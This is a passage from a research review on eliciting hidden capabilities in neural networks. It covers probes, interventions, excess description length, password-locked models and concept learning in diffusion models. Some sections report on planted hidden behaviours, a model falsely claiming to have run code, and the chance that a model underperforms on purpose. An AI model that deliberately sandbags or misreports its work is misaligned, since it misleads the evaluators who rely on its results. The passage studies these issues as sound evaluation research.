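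Further interventions suggested that the attention step uses the directions the probes found when it locates the matching bracket, so even here "decodable but unused" would be too strong a conclusion. An intervention that changes nothing is weak evidence that the information is unused, since the network may hold a second copy elsewhere or later layers may compensate.

In larger models, probes vary in how well they predict which information the model uses. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear methods could identify a word's category from the hidden states of four models. Changing the directions involved affected the predictions of two Llama models fairly strongly, but often affected those of Qwen3 14B only weakly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that classifies statements as true or false, and broke its direction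 down into smaller features of the model's internal activity. Features chosen partly by how strongly they were active changed the model's answers nearly three times as often as the features closest to the probe's direction.

It also matters which output an intervention changes. Liang and colleagues corrupted a shape in the input and then restored its hidden state, which often brought back the original relation in the probe's prediction. They didn't check the model's answer in this experiment, so it only confirms that the probe depends on those hidden states. When they tried steering the models' own answers from "no constraint" to "parallel", at most 7% changed as intended, no better overall than with random directions. This result doesn't settle whether the models use the relation, because one shared direction may be too crude to change it.

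### What an intervention can supply

An intervention can produce the right output without using the model's own abilities, much as a prompt can contain the answer. The logit of "are" is *h* · *w*(are), where *h* is the last hidden state. Adding a large enough multiple of *w*(are) − *w*(is) to *h* will therefore put "are" above "is" after any prompt, even in a model that cannot tell singular from plural. Patching the entire last hidden state is no more informative, because it copies the answer from the other run.

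Interventions earlier in the network can give misleading results in a less obvious way, by creating hidden states that no real input would produce. Grant and colleagues give an example in which a network's natural hidden states are pairs of numbers that fill a disc of radius *r* centred on (0, 0). The points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) both lie on its edge. A patch that takes the first number from one and the second from the other creates the point (*r*, *r*), which is *r*√2 from the centre, about 41% more than the radius. Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention on real models also pushed hidden states away from their natural range.

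An unnatural hidden state is sometimes harmless because the later layers ignore how it differs from a natural one. But it can also activate a pathway through the network that ordinary inputs never use. The model then gives the expected answer, and the researcher credits a mechanism that played no part in producing it.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this happens by planting such pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts, so the models' answers stayed the same, but an unusual hidden state could activate them. In one task, the model continued a sentence about a king or a queen with "he" or "she", and the researchers trained an intervention to switch the pronoun. For the three kinds of planted pathway that caused visibly unusual activity in single units, 81% to 100% of the intervention's successes relied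 mainly on the planted pathways, which were easier to use than the model's own. On subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

These figures show what can happen in a model with a planted pathway, not how often natural ones cause trouble. When Liu and Chen checked unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions seemed to depend on unusual activity. That figure may be too low, because the check misses many cases. In the modified models, it caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes if single units were visibly outside their normal range, but at most 2.6% if each unit looked normal and only the combination was odd. When Liu and Chen barred the intervention from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30% of its successes on agreement in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B appeared to depend on unusual activity.

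The distance between an altered hidden state and natural ones doesn't reliably show whether an intervention worked through the model's own mechanism. On the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to stay closer to natural hidden states than those that succeeded through the model's own mechanism. A small change was enough to activate the planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often took a larger one.

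### Inputs that bring out the behaviour

Testers can avoid these problems by leaving the hidden states alone and changing only the input. One undemanding way to test grammar is to give the model two sentences that differ in a single word, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and see which it considers more probable. The model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the tester adds up the logarithms:

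log *P*(sentence) = sum of log *P*(token given all earlier tokens)

The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The two sentences should be nearly identical, because probability also depends on other things, including how common the words are and how plausible the sentence is. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023) complain in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that companies have been closing off this access. Two days before their paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped providing the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its GPT-3.5 models.

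A short cue can improve measured accuracy. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) tested agreement in 101 languages by comparing the probabilities that models gave to the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in more than 121,000 pairs. They then put a statement in the same language before each sentence, such as "Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch" ("This is a sentence in German"). Average accuracy for the largest base model in each of six families rose from 81.9% to 84.0%. The gains were larger in languages with little text on the web. Since the cue was the same for both sentences in a pair, it couldn't reveal which was grammatical, so it probably helped the models apply knowledge they already had.

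Testers who try many prompts and keep the best one can mistake lucky guesses for capability. A model that guesses on 20 yes-or-no questions has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. If a tester tries 100 prompts and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one prompt reaches that score is about 88%. Testers can correct for this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another, as Choo and colleagues did when choosing layers for their probes. Another measure, pass@k, is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is right, but it also counts lucky guesses as successes.

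### Asking a question

Most people who use a chatbot read its answers and never see its probabilities, so a model's score in ordinary use depends on how well it answers questions. Hu and Levy were the first to systematically compare models' answers with the probabilities they assign to sentences, using six models from the GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 families. In one experiment, the model had to say which of two numbered sentences was better English. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave scores at least as good as asking the model, much as Hu and Frank found. The less a question resembled plain next-word prediction, the less the models' answers agreed with the sentence probabilities.

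The two tests give different scores for the same weights because answering the question takes more steps than comparing probabilities. A language model already computes probabilities, so comparing them requires nothing more from it. To give an answer, the model has to interpret the question, compare two sentences within a longer prompt, and express the result as "1" or "2". It may also favour one numeral regardless of the sentences.

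Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer such questions cannot prove that it lacks a grammatical rule. They also proposed a version of the competence–performance distinction for language models, treating the probabilities of isolated sentences as competence and answers to prompts as performance. They were partly replying to Katzir, who had based his case against language models on asking ChatGPT to compare sentences.

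The gap has survived into recent models, though not in all of them. Chen and Jumelet also asked their models which sentence in each pair was grammatical. These are the average accuracies for the largest model in each family, before and after the further training that makes a model follow instructions and suit users' preferences:

| | Comparing probabilities | Asking which sentence is grammatical |
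|---|---|---|
| Base models | 81.9% | 70.1% |
| After further training | 78.3% | 69.6% |

On average, instruction training didn't help models answer questions, and the gap between their probability scores and their answers narrowed only because the probability scores fell. Part of that fall may come from the test, because Chen and Jumelet gave base models plain text but put the sentences into a chat format for the instruction-trained models. Languages in which a base model had a large gap also tended to have a large gap after instruction training, which suggests that much of the difficulty arises in pretraining.

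The averages hide big differences between models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model scored 80.9% when measured by probabilities but only 54.5%, barely above chance, when asked. The largest Gemma 4 base model had almost no gap, and after further training it did about six points better when asked than by probabilities. Within the older Gemma 3 family, the gap shrank as models grew. In the seven languages with the most text on the web, it fell from 47 points in the smallest base model to 7 in the largest. Asking is therefore not always the harder test, and neither method can replace the other. The study covers only agreement, and the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped them answer.

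Ordinary use also depends on the model. A chatbot normally receives questions, but comparing probabilities is closer to what a base model was trained to do. If a base model fails the question but passes the comparison, its capability may therefore not be latent, because the comparison is the kind of test that suits it.

He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, added a probe to the comparison between prompting and probabilities. On syntax, their models averaged 56.1% when asked which of two sentences was better, did better when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences, and reached 97% when a probe was applied to the last layer. The researchers took the probe's score as the models' true competence and concluded that even probabilities can understate it.

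The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. To allow for memorisation, they trained the same probe on random vectors, one for each sentence, and reduced the real score if this probe beat chance. With a raw score of 0.90 and a random-vector score of 0.60, for example, the corrected score would be 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. But random vectors contain no information about the words, so this control doesn't measure how much a probe could learn from the words alone or from an untrained network. The probe also learned from labelled examples of good and bad sentences, which the models didn't get when answering. The 97% shows that the last layer contains enough information to separate the two kinds of sentence, but showing that the models use that information when they write would require an intervention.

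## Telling an elicited capability from a taught one

Suppose two language models do no better than chance on four-way multiple-choice questions. After training on the same 100 solved questions, both get about 90% of new ones right. One may have already learned the subject and needed the examples only to identify the task, while the other learned the subject from the examples. Their scores match before and after training, so we can't tell from the scores which is which. The Codex condition about fine-tuning doesn't distinguish them either, because 100 questions is far less data than either model was pretrained on.

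*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns against using the type of training to tell an elicited capability from a taught one. A gain from either fine-tuning on solved examples or *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for its better answers, may mean only that the model has become more reliable at something it could already do. We therefore can't assume that fine-tuning brings out old capabilities and reinforcement learning creates new ones. The difference might lie in how much the training had to supply.

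### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues measure that amount in bits of information. Their measure, *excess description length* (EDL), uses the model's loss on each training example just before the model learns from it:

EDL = (sum of these losses over *n* training examples) − *n* × (final loss on new examples)

The loss on a correct answer is 1 bit if the model gave that answer a probability of one half. It is 2 bits if the probability was one quarter, as when a model guesses among four options.

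Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, with short messages for likely answers and long ones for unlikely ones. Both then train their copies on that answer in exactly the same way, and Alice sends the next one. The sum of the losses is the total length of her messages. Even the fully trained model would leave some uncertainty about each answer, and the second part of the formula subtracts the message length due to that uncertainty. The rest is information that went into improving the model.

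The two models in the opening example both start with a loss of 2 bits per question. Suppose both end at 0.2 bits on new questions, but the first model's loss drops to that level after two examples. Its losses add up to 2 × 2 + 98 × 0.2 = 23.6 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.2 = 20 leaves an EDL of 3.6 bits. If the second model's loss falls evenly from 2 to 0.2, it averages 1.1 bits, so the sum is 110 and the EDL is about 90. The second model took in about 25 times as much information to make the same improvement.

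A low EDL suggests elicitation only when the model has improved a lot. A model that learns nothing from the 100 questions starts and ends at 2 bits, so its EDL is zero.

### Toy models of learning

Donoway and colleagues work through several idealised cases to show what EDL measures. In one, the answers to the training questions are random. Encoding 100 four-way answers takes about 2 bits each, or 200 bits in all. A model may memorise them, but its loss on new questions stays at 2 bits or more per question, so EDL is about 200 − 200 = 0. Researchers can therefore check their measurements by shuffling the answers, which should bring EDL down to about zero, or below zero if memorising makes the model worse on new questions.

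In another case, *hypothesis collapse*, one example can be enough to elicit a capability. The question "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A model that can add may still fail because it hasn't identified which kind of answer the tester wants, and a single solved example can settle this. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight interpretations of a task, and each gives a different answer to the first example. The correct answer then has a probability of one eighth, so encoding it takes 3 bits. After that example, the model can use the correct interpretation for every later question. If it makes no further mistakes, its EDL is 3 bits, however many questions it can now answer.

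A yes-or-no answer can supply at most one bit on average, but a particular answer can supply more. If seven of the eight interpretations predict "no" and the correct one predicts "yes", then "yes" has a probability of one eighth and supplies 3 bits. One of Donoway and colleagues' propositions limits a single yes-or-no answer to one bit, but that limit also holds only for the average over possible answers.

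Learning the format of an answer can distort the measure. Suppose every training answer begins with "The answer is". The model soon learns to write these words, whether or not it can work out what comes next. If the loss on them is 15 bits in each of the first two examples and almost nothing afterwards, they add about 30 bits to EDL, far more than the 3.6 bits that the first model needed for the task itself. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the loss on the part of the output that contains the answer.

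Teaching often involves many separate pieces of knowledge. A task might depend on 50 facts, with each training example revealing one at random. A handful of examples barely raises the test score, because most test questions concern other facts. As the training set grows, each example contributes more on average, until most facts have appeared and further examples mostly repeat them. In Donoway and colleagues' model of this process, EDL per example peaks when the number of training examples is about 1.79 times the number of facts, or roughly 90 examples here.

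This leads to a prediction that researchers can test without a fixed cut-off in bits, by training copies of a model on sets of different sizes and plotting EDL per example against set size. The curve should fall from the start if training elicits a capability, because the first few examples produce most of the improvement, and should rise before it falls if training teaches one. Format learning can distort the beginning of the curve, which is another reason to leave the wording out of the count.

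### What EDL depends on

EDL depends on the model, its training data and the training method. Suppose a lower learning rate delayed the first model's drop in loss until it had seen 40 examples. Its EDL would be 40 × 1.8 = 72 bits instead of 3.6, even though the model had the same capabilities at the start. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as legitimate, since some methods learn more efficiently than others. But researchers therefore have to use the same training method when they compare models, and no single figure, such as 50 bits, can separate elicitation from teaching in every case.

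The measure also gives little weight to rare cases. If a model learns a rule that saves one bit on 1% of test questions, the average gain is only 0.01 bits per question. An important skill that rarely comes up could therefore barely affect EDL. EDL also does not show how a model improved. The model may have learned a shortcut that works on both the training and the test questions. The theory so far covers only fine-tuning on examples with given answers, not reinforcement learning.

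Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure defined without reference to any training method. It is the length of the shortest program that can reach a given score on a task when it has access to a model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of adjusted weights, so the measure can be used to compare all three ways of adapting a model. If a short program is enough, most of the necessary information was already in the model.

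They estimated these lengths for mathematics, translation and following instructions. A program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some of the tasks. Models fresh from pretraining typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach the best scores. Pretraining had already made these scores possible, but post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, let far shorter programs reach them.

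This measure gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest program, because no procedure can find that program in general. It also leaves out the work of finding a program, so a one-line prompt counts as very short even if the search for it took months. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled length at which adaptation stops being superficial, so their measure doesn't settle where elicitation ends either.

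### Experiments on information

*Bits That Count* (2026) tested EDL on language models of several families and sizes, with tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had a capability, very little information, in many cases a few bits from a single example, could unlock a large part of its best performance. Teaching a new capability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

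*Bits That Count* uses controlled experiments to test whether elicited capabilities have low EDL, comparing models that differ in what they know beforehand. Using low EDL to label a capability as elicited would make the test circular. Donoway and colleagues describe one experiment in which researchers first taught a model a skill such as multiplication written with an operator sign. Learning a related task, which had previously looked like teaching, then looked like elicitation and required about 10 to 100 times less information. When the researchers shuffled the answers, EDL dropped to nearly zero, as the toy model predicts.

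The experiment supports the claim that prior knowledge causes the difference, but it is less helpful for a model whose training history nobody controlled. Such a model may already know half of what a task requires, in which case fine-tuning would elicit that half and teach the rest. EDL would combine both in one total.

### Counting parameters

Another way to estimate how much of a capability was missing is to count the parameters that training has to change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half the performance gap between pretrained and fully fine-tuned models, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. If a pretrained model scored 40% and its fully fine-tuned version scored 80%, recovering half the gap would raise the score to 60%, and recovering 95% would raise it to 78%.

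The share of the gap that training recovered followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters increased. This pattern held across task types and model families, and when the models could use more computation to answer. But the parameter counts are upper bounds on what elicitation requires, because a better choice of parameters or training method might need fewer.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, show how much the training method matters. They trained a handful of numbers that a fixed formula turned into small changes throughout a network. Their model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already gone through instruction training, and the task was a set of school-level maths problems. Its scores depended on how they trained these numbers:

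| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning needs more trainable parameters because the model has to imitate everything in a worked solution, including irrelevant details of wording. In their reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions, and its only feedback was whether each final answer was right. The same capability in the same model can therefore seem easy to elicit with one training method and much harder with another.

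The 13 trained parameters occupy only 26 bytes, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. But the 15-point gain may exaggerate how much mathematical ability was hidden. In another set of tests in the same paper, which used a baseline measured by other researchers, the model scored 88.2% on these problems before this training and 91.8% after 13 parameters were trained. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from the required answer format.

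Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned the idea into a test for behaviours that a model shows only in unusual situations. They fine-tune a model on open examples of a behaviour but update only a random fraction of the trainable parameters. They then divide the resulting score by the score after updating all of them. For example, a score of 48 out of 100 with the restriction and 60 without it gives a ratio of 0.8. A high ratio suggests that the model already had the tendency, provided that other models or behaviours give a lower one.

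Kane and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model. An earlier automated search had found prompts that made the model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of its parameters, they got a ratio of 0.64 for the false claims and zero for the other two behaviours. They also tested five models in which they had planted hidden behaviours. Ten prompting methods could not distinguish these from ordinary models, but training 5% of the parameters distinguished all five.

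The test can't distinguish between models if the fraction of parameters is too small, because no model learns the behaviour, or too large, because every model does. The best range was 3–10% for most of the planted behaviours but 10–50% for one, a habit of leaving tasks unfinished. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the test misses a hidden behaviour or falsely detects one.

The results from Kane and colleagues also show why a large training requirement doesn't prove that a capability was missing. Gemma3-27b, a Google model, sometimes writes as if in distress after a long conversation. Updating 5% of its parameters brought out this behaviour almost as strongly as updating all of them. Getting it to answer English questions in Greek required updating at least 25%. The behaviours were chosen because the models could already produce them, so Gemma was able to answer in Greek but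 wasn't in the habit of doing so. The amount of training needed can reflect how far a behaviour is from a model's habits as well as what the model knows.

### Capabilities that researchers planted

To measure how well elicitation works, researchers need models whose hidden capabilities they already know. Few natural examples exist, so Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made their own for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). A *password-locked model* performs well if the prompt contains a password, and otherwise about as badly as a much weaker model. The researchers knew how well each model did with the password, so they could check how much of that performance an elicitation method recovered without it.

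Fine-tuning on good solutions worked best. On tasks that required a long answer, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single solved example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is because a full solution contains more information than a choice among four options and is harder to memorise.

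The training also brought out capabilities that the examples didn't cover. One model had both its coding and its maths ability locked, and training it on solved examples of either one improved both. Fine-tuning on one subject could unlock others even when each had a different password. But examples from a subject that had never been locked did little to restore performance on the locked ones.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the solutions came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models became better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their performance with the password, even with more examples. Fine-tuning on good explanations of mistakes in code also left the models below that level, probably because they couldn't imitate the explanations well. A low score after fine-tuning may therefore result from the teacher's limits or a mismatch between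 the teacher and the model.

Reinforcement learning can work without example solutions if there is a way to recognise good answers. In one version, the model answered 640 problems, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, then repeated the process. This recovered most of the hidden ability to write code and explain mistakes in it, if the locked model's initial answers were good enough. Some models solved so few maths problems at the start that there was little to reward. Models that began by producing random tokens made no progress because none of their answers were right.

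Prompting usually failed on these models. Neither a few correct examples in the prompt nor simple attempts to bypass the lock helped. Only prompts very close to the password improved the results.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on a new kind of model whose capabilities were harder to bring out. On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the full capability of both kinds, but steering did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked on the new kind. Combining methods appeared to help, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever testers have the access to do it.

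The studies used different models and prompts, so their results for prompting don't contradict each other. But they show that prompting's success with one task or model is only weak evidence that it will work with another. A tester who had tried prompting only on Hofstätter and colleagues' multiple-choice questions would have been overconfident about using it for code.

### Whether planted capabilities resemble natural ones

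Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why their models may be easier to unlock than models with naturally hidden capabilities. A password is a simple condition, and a natural capability might depend on context in more complicated ways. Their models were also trained directly on the hidden skill, which may have made it unusually easy to elicit. Reinforcement learning may have had an easier start than usual because even the poor answers were attempts at the right kind of solution. A model with a naturally hidden capability might never make such attempts, which would leave nothing to reward.

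One of these worries was that the main results depended on a thin layer of late training. They tested this with small networks that applied a series of simple functions to numbers. Some networks learned the functions before acquiring the lock, while others were locked from the start of training. The latter needed two to four times as many solved examples, but the total was still small, which makes the worry less likely to be correct. However, the networks had only 18 million parameters and the task was very artificial, so the factor may not hold for large language models.

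Kane and colleagues provide some evidence from natural cases. Their test worked on behaviours that Gemma and Qwen had acquired in ordinary training, as well as on planted ones. But the natural behaviours were tendencies, such as making false claims about running code, rather than hidden skills. The planted models show that elicitation can recover a hidden capability, sometimes from one example, but not how often it would recover one that nobody had planted.

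### What failed elicitation can establish

A failed attempt to elicit a capability is strong evidence that it is absent only if the attempt would probably have succeeded had it been present. Suppose a team thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a capability. If their method elicits 90% of the capabilities that are present and never falsely indicates one that is absent, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the capability from 50% to about 9%. If the method elicits only 30%, a failure lowers it to about 41%.

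But nobody knows this success rate for natural capabilities. Researchers can estimate it with password-locked models, but only because they can see how well those models perform with the password. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that such a test can show only that a method recovers performance up to a level researchers can already observe. Some capabilities may lie beyond that level, where researchers have nothing to compare the result with.

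The essay, from an AI safety organisation, focuses more on ordinary failures than exotic ones. Experts' time is expensive, so there may be too few good examples to train a model on. The examples may also teach the model an approach that doesn't suit it. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did, so a model trained to copy human solutions might do worse than one that could work in its own way. If a model is better than any available expert, the experts can't demonstrate its full ability and may not recognise its best answers.

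Redwood Research also notes that a model might underperform on purpose, which would weaken the inference from a failed test to a missing capability.

Testers can make a failure more informative by trying the same procedure on a similar model known to have the capability, such as a later checkpoint. If the procedure fails there too, the examples may have been bad. Even with a good comparison, a failure shows only that this method, with this much data and computing power, did not bring the capability out. A better method may later succeed with the same weights.

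More training makes a failure stronger evidence that the model lacked the capability, but it makes a success harder to interpret. A model that succeeds after one example almost certainly had most of the capability already, whereas its failure would prove little. If a model still fails after ten thousand good examples, enough to teach a similar model from scratch, it probably lacked the capability at the start. If it had succeeded, the examples might have taught it. Testers who want to draw conclusions from both outcomes can start with very few examples, add more in steps, and record when performance changes.

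## Capabilities that form before ordinary prompts can reach them

Park and colleagues call a capability hidden when a model has acquired it but naive prompting, with the same kind of input the model saw in training, does not bring it out. Their main evidence comes from the small image generators described earlier. Each training image was 32 pixels square and showed one circle, red or blue and large or small, at a random position. They used 2,048 images of each combination of colour and size except small blue circles, which they held out for testing.

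The networks were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image is left. During training, a diffusion model receives a noisy image with its prompt and learns to predict the noise. Instead of words, each prompt contained three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue, and one for size. An *embedding module* turned these numbers into vectors, which the rest of the network used to draw the circle. A separate classifier, which made no mistakes on its own test images, classified the results by colour and size.

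### Concept space and concept signal

Accuracy alone doesn't show what a network draws when it gets a request wrong, so Park and colleagues plot its output as a point in *concept space*, where each axis stands for one property of the images. With colour on the horizontal axis and size on the vertical, large red circles are at (0, 0), large blue at (1, 0), small red at (0, 1) and small blue at (1, 1). The output's coordinates are the average probabilities that the classifier assigns to "blue" and "small", so an output at (0.1, 0.95) is probably red and almost certainly small.

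A process *G* turns a vector *z* into an image, and each entry of *z* sets one property. Concept space is the set of all such vectors. The properties vary independently, so a circle's colour can change without its size changing.

In this framework, a model has the *capability* to alter a concept if, for any class of images it saw in training, it can produce the class that differs only in that concept. For example, a network that can alter colour and has seen small red circles must be able to produce small blue ones. The definition doesn't specify a prompt, so success with an unusual prompt or an intervention counts, as it does under the Codex conditions.

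How fast a network learns a concept depends on the *concept signal*, which measures how much the image changes when the value of the concept changes slightly:

σᵢ = |∂*G*(*z*)/∂*z*ᵢ|

Suppose red circles have colour values of about (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and blue ones about (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). Switching from red to blue then changes two of the three values by 0.8. If the colours are (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), the switch changes those two values by only 0.2. A network that ignores the colour in its prompt makes larger errors in the first case, so training pushes it harder to use the colour.

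Park and colleagues varied the contrast between red and blue and the difference between large and small. They then counted the steps a network needed to reach 80% accuracy on small blue circles, the combination missing from its training. Networks learned faster when these differences were larger. When the researchers brought the two colours closer together, they also reduced the variation within each colour by the same factor. Otherwise, the reds and blues might have come close enough for a network to reach the missing combination just by blending what it had seen.

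### The drift and the sudden turn

A network asked for small blue circles, a combination it has not seen in training, first moves towards one it has seen. It draws small red circles if size has the stronger signal and large blue ones if colour does. Park and colleagues call this *concept memorization*. If training stopped at this stage, the network might seem able only to match an unfamiliar request to the nearest familiar one. With more training, its path through concept space turns sharply towards small blue. The more unequal the signals, the closer the network gets to the seen combination and the longer it takes to turn away from it. In the run that Park and colleagues examined most closely, neither the loss nor the accuracy showed when the turn happened.

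They describe this path with an equation in which the network moves towards a shifting target. Take the case where size has the stronger signal. The target for size is 1 ("small") throughout, while the target for colour moves from 0 ("red") to 1 ("blue") around a time *t̂*:

colour target at time *t* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*t* − *t̂*)))

Five units of time before *t̂*, the colour target is 0.007. It is 0.5 at *t̂* and 0.993 five units later. The network approaches both targets at speeds proportional to the remaining distance:

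rate of change of colour = (colour target − colour) / *a*

rate of change of size = *a* × (1 − size)

The number *a* depends on the difference between the two concept signals, and when *a* is above 1, size responds faster than colour. The simulated path heads for small red and then bends towards small blue, much like the paths of the real networks. But the equation doesn't explain the turn, because the researchers set the change of target by hand.

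Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, derive a similar path from the mathematics of training. (Four of the five researchers behind the circle experiments took part.) They replace drawing with a simpler task, in which a network has to output the same numbers it receives. The training examples cluster around points on separate axes, such as (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the test is the combination (2, 1). If a network has one layer and starts with very small weights, its output on each axis grows like this:

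share of the correct value = 1 − e^(−*rt*), where *r* = *v* + *m*²/*s*

Here *m* is the cluster's distance from zero, which represents the concept signal, *v* is the variance of the examples along that axis, and *s* is the number of concepts. If two concepts have distances of 2 and 1 and almost no variance, their rates are 2 and 0.5. At time 1, the network has reached 86% of the correct value for the strong concept and 39% for the weak one.

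A one-layer network learns each axis separately, so its output takes no detour. In a two-layer network, the connections affect one another. Early in training, the network also strengthens wrong connections, which carry the strong concept into the output for the weak one. These can happen to move the output towards the test point. The correct connection for the strong concept then grows large enough to suppress them, and the output moves back towards a training cluster. When the correct connection for the weak concept grows, the output moves towards the test point again. Yang and colleagues saw the same fall, rise and fall in error when they trained diffusion models to draw circles. An early improvement on an unseen combination therefore doesn't always mean that a network is learning to make it.

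### Getting small blue circles early

To find out when the capability forms, Park and colleagues took checkpoints from five runs with different random starting weights. They used a setting with a weak colour signal and requested small blue circles in three ways:

- The naive prompt used a blue from the range the network had seen in training, such as (0.4, 0.4, 0.6).
- The exaggerated prompt, which they call overprompting, used a stronger blue, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95).
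- The latent intervention used an ordinary prompt but altered the vector *h* that the embedding module made from it. The researchers added a multiple of the part of *h* that stood for "blue" and subtracted a multiple of the part that stood for "large".

The exaggerated prompts and the interventions worked in all five runs from around step 6,000, at about the time of the sharp turn. Naive prompts began to work around step 8,000 in some runs and still failed in others when training ended at step 20,000. Before the turn, none of the three methods worked in any run.

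Classifier-free guidance is a standard way to make a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely. It amplifies the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. This too helped only after the turn, which remained sharp however strong the guidance was.

Park and colleagues hypothesise that a network learns to manipulate a concept suddenly and at a predictable point in training, but that the delay before ordinary prompts elicit this ability can be arbitrarily long. They distinguish this from grokking for two reasons. Their test uses a combination missing from the training data, and they find a sudden change inside the network, where studies of grokking have found gradual progress.

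The agreement between exaggerated prompts and interventions is weaker confirmation than it may seem. The researchers found the "blue" part of *h* by feeding the strongest blue, (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), through the embedding module, so the intervention is close to an exaggerated prompt applied one step later. They also tried five strengths of blue at each checkpoint and reported the best result. The weakest of the five was the ordinary prompt, so exaggerated prompts could hardly have scored worse than ordinary ones. But picking the best of five cannot explain the main result, since the stronger blues worked reliably in runs where the ordinary one never did.

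### Why ordinary prompts might lag behind

Park and colleagues propose that learning happens in two phases. In the first, the network learns separate internal controls for colour and size, which it can in principle set in any combination, but the embedding module still turns the request for a small blue circle into the wrong settings. In the second, training corrects how the module turns prompts into settings.

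If this is right, an earlier checkpoint should succeed with a better embedding module. The researchers took the module from the end of each run, put it into earlier checkpoints of the same run and used ordinary prompts. In some runs, this produced small blue circles from about the same step as the exaggerated prompts did, but in others it failed. They report that the swap worked when the final checkpoint could itself follow ordinary prompts. This fits the explanation, because a module that never learned the right mapping would not help an earlier checkpoint. Still, they conclude only that the two parts of the network might divide the work in this way in some runs. In *Hidden Learning Dynamics of Capability Before Behavior in Diffusion Models*, Park suggests measuring how well the embedding separates the concepts as another indicator of capability.

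A simpler explanation for much of the same evidence is that the network might respond to colour in the right way but too weakly. In the one-layer example from Yang and colleagues, the output for the weak concept had reached 39% of its correct value. That network is linear, so multiplying its input for that concept by about 2.5 would give the correct output. The stronger input would make up for the weak response, and the network has no separate set of controls that only the right prompt can reach.

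Yang and colleagues didn't test exaggerated prompts. A linear network would respond to such prompts more and more as training went on, whereas the small blue circles appeared suddenly. The successful transplants locate the problem in the embedding module, at least in some runs, but they don't show whether the early module's signal was wrong or only weak. Either way, the rest of the network could draw small blue circles before ordinary prompts produced them.

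### Prompts that leave something out

Every prompt in the circle experiment specified both colour and size, but real captions leave details out. People rarely mention that a strawberry is red, so a model may learn redness as part of what "strawberry" means. When Park and colleagues prompted PixArt-α, a text-to-image model, for a yellow strawberry, it generated a red one.

Researchers reproduced the problem by training networks on images of red circles, blue circles and red triangles, then asking for blue triangles. They hid the word "red" in some of the prompts for red triangles. The more prompts they altered, the longer the networks took to learn to draw blue triangles, and the more the colour of the triangles shifted from blue through purple to red. When "red" was missing from every prompt for a red triangle, the networks drew red triangles even when asked for blue ones.

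Another simple equation fits this shift:

target for blueness = 1 − 0.01 × percentage of "red triangle" prompts with "red" hidden

When half of the prompts are altered, the target is 0.5, or purple. As with the earlier equation, the researchers assumed the shift in the target and then checked that the simulated paths resembled the real ones.

Some of this damage affected only the networks' observed behaviour, not their capability. With "red" hidden in half of the prompts, exaggerated prompts reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while naive prompting still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. The researchers ran this comparison only at 50%. If the word is always missing, training does much less to teach the network to change a triangle's colour, so its failure may reflect a capability that never formed.

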